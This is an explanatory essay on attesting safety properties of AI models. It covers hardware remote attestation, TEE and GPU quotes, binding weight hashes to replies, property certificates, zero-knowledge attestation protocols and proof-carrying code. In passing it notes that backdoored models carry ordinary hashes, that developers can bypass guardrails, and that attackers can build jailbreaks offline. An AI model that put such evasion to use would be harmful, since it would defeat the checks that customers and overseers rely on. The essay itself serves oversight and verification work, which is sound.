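# Attesting safety properties of AI systems instead of code hashes

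## What remote attestation proves, and what counts as a safety property

Remote attestation is a protocol in which hardware signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded, so that a distant party can check it. It exists for people who must rely on a computer that somebody else controls. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a bank whose server might refuse to deal with a system that it does not know to be in a good state. Engineers have since extended the protocol to machines that run large AI models. The signed statement can now cover a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

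The statement identifies software by its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes. The hash shows which program and weights a machine has loaded, but not how they behave. Regulators and customers who ask about safety usually mean behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to help with a nerve agent or how often it invents a drug dose. Linking the hash to behaviour takes further evidence, which the hardware does not produce.

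The word "attestation" also has a looser meaning. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI, applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and to the paperwork that supports annual model reviews. Such an assurance may rest only on its author's signature. The hardware protocol guarantees less, but each of its steps can be checked.

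### From start-up to a signed quote

In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the director of an industry consortium, uses an example to explain why attestation needs hardware. Bursell asks a colleague to run a program inside a protected environment, and the colleague reports having done so. The report gives little assurance, because Bursell wanted the protected environment precisely because Bursell did not trust the colleague. The statement therefore has to come from a part of the machine that its owner cannot rewrite.

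Remote attestation relies on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code, weights or data, which the machine records when it loads or uses them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. With SHA-256, changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. There are practical ways to find such pairs for the older SHA-1. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), the IETF's guidance on attesting network equipment, therefore advises designers against chips that depend on SHA-1, since an attacker could build an implant with the same hash as the genuine file.

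A computer starts up in stages, and under attestation each stage measures the next before launching it. Fedorkow and colleagues describe this for machines with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with eight to twenty-four registers that each hold one hash. Software cannot write to these registers directly. It can only extend one, which means that the chip hashes the old contents together with the new measurement *m* and stores the result:

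new register = H(old register ‖ *m*)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. Suppose the firmware measures the bootloader as *m*₁, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel as *m*₂, and the kernel measures an application as *m*₃. From a starting value *r*₀ the register arrives at H(H(H(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃). A doctored kernel cannot hide, because the bootloader recorded its hash before it ran. Once running, it can extend the register further, but to get back to the value that the genuine kernel would have left, it would need an input that hashes to a chosen output. That amounts to breaking H.

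The register's final value also depends on the order of events. Operating systems load things in varying order, so there may be no single correct final value. The machine therefore keeps a log of every measurement alongside the register. The log doesn't need a separate signature, because anyone can recompute the chain from its entries and check that the result matches the register.

Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, the verifier must assume that the first measurement is correct, and if it is wrong, the whole chain of measurements is worthless.

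The chip puts the register values into a quote and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The quote also contains a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a quote from a clean machine and present it later from a different one. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier picked the number. The measurements themselves may be older, dating back to the last restart, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state can change immediately after the chip signs.

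The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of approved software that usually come from the software's maker. This method, called binary attestation, reports exact hashes and nothing about behaviour. Fedorkow and colleagues explain that a match shows the device runs a known, unaltered package, but the device's owner still has to decide whether that package is right for the job.

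### The roles in the IETF architecture

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation among several roles. An Attester, which most papers on AI call the prover, produces Evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which a Relying Party uses to decide whether to hand over data or grant access. One organisation often acts as both Verifier and Relying Party, and "verifier" then covers both roles. An Endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the signing key sits in genuine hardware, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the Verifier compares with the Evidence.

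The messages can travel by two routes. In the "passport" model, the machine obtains a result from the Verifier once and shows it to many Relying Parties. In the "background-check" model, the Relying Party receives the raw Evidence and forwards it to a Verifier to evaluate. Either way, a customer who cannot judge firmware hashes can rely on a specialist who can.

This architecture allows more kinds of checks than binary attestation uses, including checks of properties. A Verifier may test whether a value equals a reference, falls within a range, belongs to a set, or agrees with other claims. Its result may be a yes or no, or a richer description that hides vendor-specific hardware details. "This machine has property P" is therefore a valid Attestation Result. The architecture does not define which states count as good, and refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

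### Protected memory, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A TPM records what a machine started, but by itself it does not stop the machine's operator from reading or altering memory afterwards. To prevent this, designers use a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read or change. A TEE can also produce quotes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host never holds and detects tampering.

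Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected part of a single application, called an enclave. Newer ones protect a confidential virtual machine, which includes a complete operating system and everything running in it, so developers do not have to rewrite their software. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), calls each such machine a trust domain. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the trust domain requests a report of its measurements from the processor. A special enclave on the same host confirms that the report originated there and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. Whoever receives the signed report, called a quote, can check the signature, the version of Intel's security components, the measurements, and a field of data that the trust domain supplied.

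Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces in detail. Nvidia fuses a secret into each chip, and the GPU combines it with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. The GPU uses this key to sign a report of 64 records, which hold hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root, checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked, downloads the reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. The report covers only the GPU as a device and does not identify the model it is about to run.

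The performance overhead of the protection has become small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of such systems, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU Nvidia machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, poor configurations lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the slowdown.

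The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Here it includes both makers' chips, firmware and key handling, as well as the measured software. Side-channel and physical attacks on TEEs are an ongoing threat to it.

### How the weights get into the quote

The processor measures a trust domain when it launches. A model's weights, which take up 15 gigabytes even for a small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B, are usually loaded from disk later, so that measurement doesn't cover them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, covers them through the field for user-supplied data, which Intel calls REPORTDATA. The program inside the trust domain hashes the weights as it loads them, and also hashes the inputs and outputs of its job. It puts these hashes in the field with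 the operation's name and the verifier's challenge, so the processor's report and the signed quote cover them all.

The hardware signs the field without interpreting it, so a dishonest program could write in the hash of a well-tested model while running a different one. The field is believable because the same quote contains a measurement of the program that filled it in, and the verifier can read that program's source code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument in detail. A public program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and produces *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The signed document carries *m*, the measurement of *f*, and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The verifier computes *m* from the published source and *d* from its own copies of *x* and *r*. If both match, *f* ran, and *x* and *r* are genuine because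 the code of *f* commits its true input and output. The input *s* stays secret throughout.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic sends a question *x* to a hosted model whose operator promises weights with hash H\*. The clinic adds a fresh nonce *n*. On the operator's machine, the program *f* loads the weights, hashes them, runs the model on *x* and gets the reply *r*. It places Hash(*n*, H\*, *x*, *r*) in the user-data field and requests a quote. The clinic receives the reply, the quote and the GPU's report, and makes four checks:

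1. The signature on the quote leads to Intel's root certificate, and the processor's security components are up to date.
2. The measurement of the trust domain equals the value that the clinic, or someone it trusts, computed from the published source of *f*.
3. The GPU's report carries a valid signature and matches Nvidia's reference values.
4. Hashing *n*, H\*, *x* and *r* again gives the value in the user-data field.

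If all four checks succeed, the clinic knows that *r* came from the weights H\*, run by *f* on exactly the question it sent. If the provider had used a cheaper model or edited the reply, a check would have failed. Jin and colleagues tried such tampering on a similar system. They altered a line of the measured program in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification caught every change.

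The clinic's remaining ignorance is considerable:

- It does not know what sort of model H\* is. The hash carries no trace of the training data, and a model with a hidden trigger has a hash like any other.
- It does not know whether *r* is correct or harmful. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, draws the same line for a funding agency's AI reviewer: attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", only that the declared model and scoring rules processed the unaltered application.
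- It does not know what H\* would reply to the next question, least of all to one that an attacker has designed.
- It does not know whether *f* contains a flaw that lets material loaded after the measurement take control of the program.

An attestation can also cover less than it appears to. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the code called a language model through an outside company's interface, so the signed document covered that code but not the model's weights.

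### Four kinds of safety property

Closing any of these gaps requires a definition of "safe". A safety policy is the precise rule that a proof, test or run-time check is measured against. It can be written as φ(*x*, *r*), which is true when *r* is an acceptable reply to *x*. The rule is easy to state for "never writes outside its own memory", but for "gives no useful help with a nerve agent" somebody has to choose a human or automatic judge, and the property is only as good as that judge. Once φ is fixed, a claim about a model M can take several forms that require different evidence.

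The most demanding form covers every input in a set X: for all *x* in X, φ(*x*, M(*x*)) holds. An example is an image classifier that gives a picture the same label after any change of up to 1% to its pixels. One failure refutes such a claim, and no practical amount of testing can establish it when the set is large. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten fragments. A claim of this form needs a mathematical proof, or a system built so that it cannot release an output that violates φ.

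A weaker, statistical claim is that the model violates φ with probability at most *p* on inputs drawn from a distribution D. Sampling can support this claim. If 3,000 prompts drawn independently from D produce no violation, the true rate lies below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for D, and someone trying to elicit a harmful reply does not draw prompts from D. Chantasantitam and colleagues define an attested evaluation as showing that a given score came from running a given evaluation on a given model and test set. The signature does not show whether the test set represents the inputs the model will receive in use, so an attested score alone does not support a statistical claim about those inputs.

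Other properties concern how the model was trained, such as whether its developer trained it only on a particular dataset or fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. These facts are hard to recover from the finished weights, so the evidence has to come from a record made during training. In *PAL\*M*, such a record ties together the hashes of the training data, the settings, the architecture and the resulting weights. Using this record to support a claim about the model's behaviour requires a further argument that this kind of training produces that behaviour.

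A property may also concern one answer or action: φ(*x*, *r*) holds for this *x* and this *r*. A check at the moment of use can supply the evidence. The check is often done by a guardrail, which is a program or second model that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Jin and colleagues attest that a named guardrail ran before the system sent a given reply. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety, because the guardrail can err and a malicious developer can learn to bypass it.

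A proof that a property holds for every input in X also shows that it holds for each individual answer to an input in X, and that the violation rate is zero on any distribution confined to X. The reverse inferences fail. A thousand replies that passed a check do not bound the violation rate on other inputs, and a low violation rate does not rule out a violation on a critical prompt.

### The two-step inference

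Any argument from attestation to safety has the same shape:

1. The hardware shows that system S ran on this machine.
2. Other evidence shows that S has property P.
3. So P holds of what ran here.

The logic is sound if S is the same system in both premises, but it is easy to miss a mismatch. If a laboratory tested a model with its standing instructions and a guardrail, but the quote covers only the weights, the conclusion does not follow. Compressing the weights to lower precision, a routine step before deployment, also produces a different S with a different hash, and test results for the original do not automatically apply to it. Critics were already objecting in 2004 that binary attestation ties trust too tightly to exact hashes.

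Property attestation means attesting that a system has a stated property, whichever of many configurations provides it. The hardware still signs an ordinary quote containing a measurement, not the property itself. In the classic form that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, a trusted authority gives the verifier a list of reference values that go with the property, and the verifier checks that the prover's signed measurement is on the list. The evidence that the system has the property is the authority's word. In their own system, the measured program carries out the training or the test itself, so the evidence depends instead on whether the program's code performs the operation it names. The signature still covers hashes of a model, a dataset and a score.

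For a training record, the first premise depends on a quote from the machine that trained the model, perhaps months earlier. The hash of the finished weights links that quote to one from the machine that serves the model today. Chantasantitam and colleagues propose chains of this kind, which link an attested fine-tuning run to an attested reply.

The IETF architecture permits ranges and sets of values, which loosens the comparison at the end of the first step. The second step still requires someone to establish that those values belong to systems with property P. The open question is how anyone could do this for a neural network with billions of weights.

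## The case against code hashes, and certificates from a trusted party

Security researchers faced the same problem with personal computers. In 2004, after an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group had specified the TPM, three groups of researchers published objections to binary attestation. As a remedy, two of the groups proposed that a trusted party examine a configuration and sign a statement that it has a given property. Some of the objections apply more strongly to AI models than they did to PCs, and others less strongly.

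### Identity without behaviour

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argues that the most serious flaw of binary attestation is that it identifies a program without showing how the program behaves. In its example, someone who asks whether a remote machine runs Outlook 5.1 usually wants to know whether its mail program obeys a security policy. With only a hash, the verifier has to trust the vendor about that.

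In 2004 a sceptical verifier could sometimes check a program without trusting its vendor. If the source code was public, an expert could read it, compile it and confirm that the result had the attested hash. People reading code miss bugs, but they can usually find where a program opens a network connection or writes a file. Model weights can't be reviewed this way. Nobody can identify which of a model's eight billion weights make it refuse questions about nerve agents. Researchers can identify some of what a network has learned, but they can't tell from the weights how it will answer an arbitrary prompt.

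Many developers also keep their weights secret, so the verifier cannot compute the reference hash. As Imamura (2026) describes in *Attestable Audit*, the developer supplies the hash instead, and the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". The check still exposes a later switch to a cheaper model, but the verifier has only the developer's word for any claim about the model itself.

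Haldar and colleagues also objected that a hash is static and carries no information about a program's inputs or its state while it runs. This matters less for weights, which normally stay fixed while a model answers, but it matters a great deal for the rest of the system. For example, two services can run identical weights under different standing instructions and give quite different replies to the same question.

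### How many hashes one model can have

Software makers release patches often, and users may install any subset of them in any order. Haldar and colleagues noted that the number of possible binaries therefore grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ten independent patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and almost ten million if installation order also matters. Whoever maintains the list of approved hashes falls behind, and users may put off a security patch because their machine's new hash would not be on the list.

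Models multiply in a similar way through three routine operations, each of which produces a file with a new hash. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data. Adding an adapter gives the model a small set of extra weights that adjusts it for one task or customer, and an operator can load these alongside the original weights or merge them in. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory.

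Suppose a company has one base model, five adapters and four levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 4. The number of different weight files depends on how the company merges the adapters:

| What the company merges into the base model | Calculation | Possible files |
|---|---|---|
| At most one adapter | (5 + 1) × 4 | 24 |
| Any subset of the adapters | 2⁵ × 4 | 128 |
| Any subset, with each adapter at one of three strengths | 4⁵ × 4 | 4,096 |

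These figures assume a single rounding method and a single file format. Saving the same numbers in another format changes the hash. Merging the same adapters in a different order can also change it, because rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. The quote also covers the serving software, so ten releases of that software would raise the number of combinations from 128 to 1,280.

The company can avoid much of this by keeping the adapters in separate files and having the measured program hash each file it loads. The verifier then needs nine reference values, four for the base model and five for the adapters. However, two adapters that each leave a model's refusals intact may weaken them when loaded together, so approving the nine parts separately does not establish that all 128 models are safe.

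A changed hash also does not show how much the model's behaviour has changed. Converting the file format changes the hash but none of the answers, while a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Quantisation often has little effect on average scores, but the rounding can alter individual answers, so someone has to examine the quantised model to find out whether a safety property still holds.

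Updates also cause problems for sealed data, which a TPM encrypts so that it opens only on a machine in a chosen configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that an ordinary patch makes such data inaccessible. Similarly, if a developer releases the decryption key for secret weights only to machines with an approved quote, a security fix to the serving software can leave a machine unable to open the model until somebody updates the list of approved configurations.

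Hashes work well enough where configurations are few and stable. In the IBM research report *Property Attestation* (2004), Poritz, Schunter and colleagues accepted binary attestation for a company's own managed network, and Haldar and colleagues thought it manageable for cash machines. A large laboratory that serves a handful of models from its own data centres is in a similar position. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fine-tune and compress, are more like the PC market of 2004.

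### Disclosure and exclusion

Binary attestation reveals every measured program on a machine. Poritz and colleagues regarded this as an invasion of privacy, because a list of installed software may help to identify the machine's owner. Sadeghi and Stüble added that this disclosure saves an attacker the work of finding out what the machine runs.

The party under attestation in an AI service is usually a company, so the concern is trade secrets rather than personal privacy. The hash of a secret weight file does not help anyone reconstruct the weights, but anyone can compare it with the hashes of public models and discover that a start-up's "own" model is one of them. An attacker who finds a match can download the weights and develop jailbreaks offline. Customers can also see the day a provider changed models. Some of these disclosures benefit customers, so the privacy objection is weaker here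 than it was for home computers.

Sadeghi and Stüble worried most about competition. They predicted that content providers, unable to assess every operating system at every patch level, would approve a few mainstream ones and lock out Linux users. A current dispute over phones is similar. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that the developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system, accuse Google of using flawed security checks to keep rival systems away from services such as Google Wallet. About 35% of GrapheneOS users live in North America, where they have few other ways to pay by phone.

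A verifier can admit smaller systems without tracking every version of them. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* asks app developers to use Android's standard hardware attestation, which reports a fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system, and to add the GrapheneOS release keys to their approved list. Updates signed with the same keys then need no new entries. A verifier could likewise accept any AI model weights signed by a known developer. This would keep the list from growing with every release, but the verifier would have to trust the developer about all future releases. Verifiers would also still reject an open model fine-tuned by a hospital that none of them lists as a known developer.

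### The property certificate

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a verifier should ask for a property and leave the choice of software to the machine's owner. They defined a property informally, as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement. Their examples included strict separation between processes and built-in measures that comply with privacy law. Ideally the trusted hardware would itself determine which properties a configuration has, but they considered this difficult, if not impossible, in practice. Instead, a trusted third party evaluates configuration S in advance, concludes that it has property P, and signs a property certificate, cert(S, P).

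To rely on the certificate, someone has to check that:

- the chip's signature on the quote is valid and covers a fresh nonce;
- the certificate carries the signature of a certifier whom the verifier accepts;
- the configuration in the certificate is the one in the quote;
- the certified property is the one that the verifier asked for.

A verifier who makes these checks directly needs only the certifier's public key, not a list of approved hashes. But the verifier still sees S, which exposes the owner's configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested several ways to avoid this. A modified TPM could make the comparison and sign only P and the nonce, a small trusted service on the same machine could do the same, or the machine could prove cryptographically that a matching certificate exists.

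They also set out eight requirements for an ideal scheme. Most of them have a counterpart for a hosted AI model:

| Requirement | For a PC in 2004 | For a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The hardware attests only certified configurations | A provider gets a valid result only for a certified combination of weights, adapters and software |
| Accountability | Participants can detect misconduct by the certifier | Outsiders can see what an evaluator has signed |
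| Revokeability | The certifier can withdraw trust from broken chips | An evaluator can withdraw a certificate when someone finds a new jailbreak |
| Non-discrimination | Verifiers cannot favour a configuration or learn which one is running | A small developer's certificate counts as much as a large laboratory's |
| Unlinkability | Verifiers cannot link two attestation sessions | Little use to a company that trades under its own name |
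| Availability | Sealed data stays accessible after changes that preserve the property | A security patch does not lock a provider out of its own weights |
| Privacy | Users control which properties their machine attests | A provider decides which certificates to show |
| Reduced complexity | Extra hardware functions stay cheap | Existing TEEs can already sign a hash of the weights |

The privacy requirement becomes a weakness when a developer seeks attestation for its own product, because it can commission many evaluations and publish only the favorable ones. Imamura raises this problem for automated audits and recommends that verifiers specify the audits they require in advance, instead of accepting whatever results they receive. The same rule would suit certificates from human evaluators.

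### IBM's verification proxy

Poritz and colleagues hid the configuration from the verifier by using an intermediary called a verification proxy. The verifier sends the proxy a nonce, the identity of the machine's signing key and a trust policy that names the certifiers the verifier accepts. The proxy challenges the machine and receives an ordinary quote with the log of everything the machine has loaded. It reconstructs the configuration from the quote and log, looks up the relevant property certificates, and works out which properties the accepted certifiers support. It then sends the verifier a signed list of those properties without passing on the hashes.

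The owner must trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the verifier must trust it to report the properties correctly. IBM's solution was to attest the proxy itself by its hash. This is reasonable because a few approved versions of one small program could serve many machines. The proxy could run on a dedicated computer, on a company's firewall, or in an isolated compartment of the machine being attested.

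The arrangement can still leak information about a machine's software. If a verifier's trust policy names only one software vendor as a certifier, a positive answer reveals that the machine runs only that vendor's software. Poritz and colleagues suggested that a machine might refuse to answer under such a narrow policy.

IBM's certifiers sign statements about individual components as well as whole configurations, and the proxy combines these statements. The certifiers could be manufacturers, evaluation authorities, or companies that certify the software on their own machines. Certifying components separately is a problem for AI models with adapters, because a certificate for the base model and another for the adapter do not certify the combination.

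### Proving possession of a certificate

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) removes the need for a proxy that knows the configuration. The machine proves to the verifier that a certifier the verifier accepts has certified the configuration measured by the machine's chip. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that the statement is true.

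Let *s* be the configuration and *p* the property, both written as numbers. The certifier publishes a large number *n* and four further values *R*₀, *R*₁, *T* and *Z*, and keeps the prime factors of *n* secret. The certificate for (*s*, *p*) consists of three numbers (*A*, *e*, *v*) that satisfy

*A*^*e* · *R*₀^*s* · *R*₁^*p* · *T*^*v* = *Z* (mod *n*).

Finding a suitable *A* requires taking an *e*-th root modulo *n*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that without the factors of *n*. Only the certifier, which knows them, can therefore issue certificates. It does so once and can then stay offline.

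When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip picks a random number *r* and computes a commitment to its configuration,

*C* = *g*^*s* · *h*^*r* (mod a large prime),

where *g* and *h* are public. The random *r* hides *s* completely, but nobody can feasibly open the same *C* to a different configuration later. The chip signs *C* together with the nonce and passes *r* to the software on the host machine.

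The host then disguises its certificate. It picks a random *w* and replaces *A* with *A*′ = *A* · *T*^*w* and *v* with *v*′ = *v* − *we*. The extra factors cancel, so the equation still holds, but the verifier cannot recognise the certificate from one session to the next. Finally, the host proves in zero knowledge that it knows values *s*, *e*, *v*′ and *r* for which

*A*′^*e* · *R*₀^*s* · *T*^*v*′ = *Z* / *R*₁^*p* (mod *n*) and *C* = *g*^*s* · *h*^*r* (mod the large prime).

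The same *s* appears in both equations. The first shows that the certifier has approved *s* for property *p*. The second ties *s* to the commitment the chip signed. A host running uncertified software cannot satisfy both, because the chip, not the host, produces *C*. The verifier learns *p* and the certifier's identity, but not *s*. Chen and colleagues proved the protocol secure under standard assumptions about the difficulty of two mathematical problems, treating the hash function as perfectly random.

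### The variant without a trusted third party

Two parties who want to communicate privately may not share a certifier, or may not want one. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) presents a second protocol for them. The prover and verifier first agree on a list of acceptable configurations *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The prover then shows that its configuration is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

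The chip signs a commitment *C* = *g*^*s* · *h*^*r* as before. Both parties divide *C* by *g*^*s*ⱼ for each entry *j*, which gives *n* values *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. For the entry that matches the machine, the powers of *g* cancel and leave *y*ⱼ = *h*^*r*. The host knows *r*, so it can treat *y*ⱼ as a public key and *r* as the private key. It signs the nonce with a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds the private key to one of several public keys without revealing which one. A host whose configuration is not on the list has no such key.

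A longer list gives the prover more privacy. With four entries, a verifier guesses correctly one time in four. A verifier can also run the protocol repeatedly with different lists and see which entries the lists have in common, so Chen and colleagues advise provers to refuse short lists and to guard against repeated queries. A longer list makes the signature larger but doesn't increase the chip's computation.

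If the protocol has no certifier, the two parties must still decide for themselves which configurations have the property, or ask somebody they trust. Imamura observes that someone still has to be able to inspect every configuration on the list, which an outsider cannot do when the code or weights are secret.

### Revocation

A certificate may turn out to be wrong after the certifier signs it, for example if an attacker finds a hole in the certified software or researchers break the chip that signs the quotes. Haldar and colleagues noted that binary attestation inherited this problem from public-key cryptography. Verifiers can check a published list of revoked certificates, but if they check only at intervals, they will accept bad certificates in between, and checking at every attestation would be very inefficient. Sadeghi and Stüble mentioned short validity periods as a simple but unsatisfying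 alternative.

Hiding the configuration makes revocation harder, since the verifier cannot look up a hash it never sees. Chen and colleagues solved this in 2006 by making the prover show that its hidden configuration *s* differs from each revoked one. For each revoked configuration *s*ⱼ, the host sends a value that equals 1 if *s* = *s*ⱼ and otherwise looks random, with a proof that it computed the value correctly. The work grows with the number of revoked configurations. The certifier can publish the list, or the prover and verifier can negotiate their own.

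An untrustworthy owner might also reinstall an old version that once had a valid certificate. *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) describes a boot loader designed to prevent such rollbacks without contacting a third party each time.

Some of these drawbacks have lessened for hosted AI models. The provider is already online, so it can fetch a fresh certificate every day, and the certifier can renew one by signing it again without repeating the evaluation. If certificates are valid for one day, a revoked model's last certificate expires within a day. However, if the fault lies in trusted hardware that ran an automated evaluation, Imamura's scheme requires the evaluator to repeat the computation on repaired hardware.

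The grounds for revoking a certificate are less clear for models than for ordinary software. A bug usually affects particular versions of one program, and a patch removes it. A new jailbreak may work on many models from several developers and may have no quick fix. If a certifier withdrew every affected certificate, customers could be left with nothing to use, but if it left the certificates in place, it would be vouching for a property it knew to be false. Revocation also has no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model privately and does not need to convince a verifier.

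### What happened to the proposals

A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2005) thought property-based attestation easier to implement than the trusted virtual machine that Haldar and colleagues had proposed, but wondered whether any of the proposals would be used outside research. Four years later, Nagarajan, Varadharajan and colleagues (2009), in *Property based attestation and trusted computing*, still listed problems that limited its use in real systems. One obstacle was that the specification for the TPM chip had no command for creating and signing a commitment to the configuration, though Chen and colleagues believed a firmware change would have been enough.

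Consumer devices eventually adopted something close to IBM's proxy. *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, by Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, surveyed systems from Microsoft, Samsung, Google, Huawei and Apple. It found that complexity had significantly delayed adoption, and that collecting reference values for every component had been a major obstacle. All five systems send the evidence to a central service run by the maker of the device or operating system. The service turns the evidence into a short health report, so app developers never have to interpret a hash.

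This solved the verifier's problem but not the other two that worried critics in 2004, because the central service sees the evidence and the company that runs it decides which systems pass. GrapheneOS's complaint is about one of the five, Google's Play Integrity. Niemi and colleagues also point out that an endorsement depends on its purpose. For example, a phone maker may approve an operating-system kernel for consumers without meaning that an army should rely on it.

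### If an evaluator signed hashes of models

Suppose a state institute tests a medical model and signs cert(S, P), where P means "invented a drug dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers on a named test set". A clinic that uses the model can then check that the hash in the provider's quote matches the one in the certificate. The clinic no longer depends on the provider's own description of the model and only needs to know the institute's public key. This doesn't require new hardware. If the provider wants to keep the hash secret, the measured program inside the TEE can compute the commitment *C* from the hash of the weights and put it in the quote's user-data field, so the missing TPM command isn't needed.

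Hiding the hash would achieve less for AI models than it did for PCs, though, because customers can often recognise a model from its answers and there may be only a few certified models. It would also let a provider switch between certified models unnoticed. A clinic that has tested its procedures with one version would probably want to know about such a switch.

The institute would have to describe S completely, including the precision, the adapters, the standing instructions and any guardrail. It would then have to evaluate each variant itself. If each evaluation takes a week, evaluating all 128 variants from the earlier example in sequence would take about two and a half years. The institute could instead certify a class, such as every 8-bit rounding of certain weights by a certain program, but it would need a reason to believe that P still holds after the rounding. Without an inexpensive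 way to extend certificates to variants, developers who can afford repeated evaluations would have an advantage, and the evaluator's fees and waiting list would again exclude others.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Imamura notes that it proves the certifier signed it, but not that any inspection took place. According to Chen and colleagues, certifying organisations are usually liable only for intentional misconduct, not for weaknesses they failed to detect. Publishing every certificate would help with accountability. Imamura describes an existing proposal for a public ledger that permanently records signed claims about software. Such a ledger would expose a certifier who gave different answers to different people, but it would not distinguish a careless evaluation from a thorough one.

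All of these schemes assume that the certifier can find out whether S has property P. Sadeghi and Stüble left that question outside the scope of their paper and suggested evaluations like those of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In 2006, Chen and colleagues left the problem of deriving complex properties automatically to future research, and in 2008 they were still asking how to determine meaningful ones. An evaluator of an operating system can at least study its design and source code, but a neural network's design document describes its architecture and training, and its behaviour has to be established some other way. For ordinary software, Sadeghi and Stüble hoped that proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that the recipient can check, would eventually let a machine determine some properties without a certifier.

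## Proof-carrying code and attesting the program that checks

With proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a formal proof by machine instead of trusting a certifier. Necula and Lee introduced it for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted a kernel, the core of an operating system, to run machine code from an untrusted source inside itself, where one bad write can corrupt the whole computer. Even honest authors write faulty programs, so a signature identifying the author would not show that the code was safe.

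The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The code's producer finds the proof and sends it with the code. The recipient needs only a small checking program and does not have to consult a third party.

### One memory read, step by step

The exchange has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It sets out what the code may assume when it starts, which conditions each dangerous instruction must meet, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
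2. The producer runs a verification-condition generator over the code. This program turns the code into logical formulas, called verification conditions, which together imply that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formulas and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, and its checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting formulas. If it does, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

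In a later textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula applies this to a 16-line assembly function that adds up a list. Each entry is either an integer or a pair of integers. The list is either 0, meaning empty, or the address of a two-word cell that holds one entry and the rest of the list. The policy permits reads only from these cells and from pairs.

Line 3 of the function tests whether register *x*, which holds the list, differs from 0. If so, the program jumps to line 6, which loads the first word of the cell:

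*t* := Mem[*x*]

The generator does not run the function on an actual list. It steps through the instructions with a symbol in each register, so *x* holds an unknown value *x*₁, and it collects assumptions on the way. A note at the top of the loop states that *x* holds a list, and the jump on line 3 adds *x*₁ ≠ 0. At the read, the generator emits the condition that the address must be valid:

for every *x*₁: (*x*₁ is a list and *x*₁ ≠ 0) ⇒ addr(*x*₁)

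The producer proves this with three of the policy's rules. Under the first, a list other than 0 is a pointer to an entry followed by the rest of the list. Under the second, a pointer to several words is also a pointer to the first of them. Under the third, any pointer is a valid address, which gives addr(*x*₁). The checker only confirms that each step fits its rule. Without the test on line 3, the producer could not assume *x*₁ ≠ 0, so the first rule would not apply.

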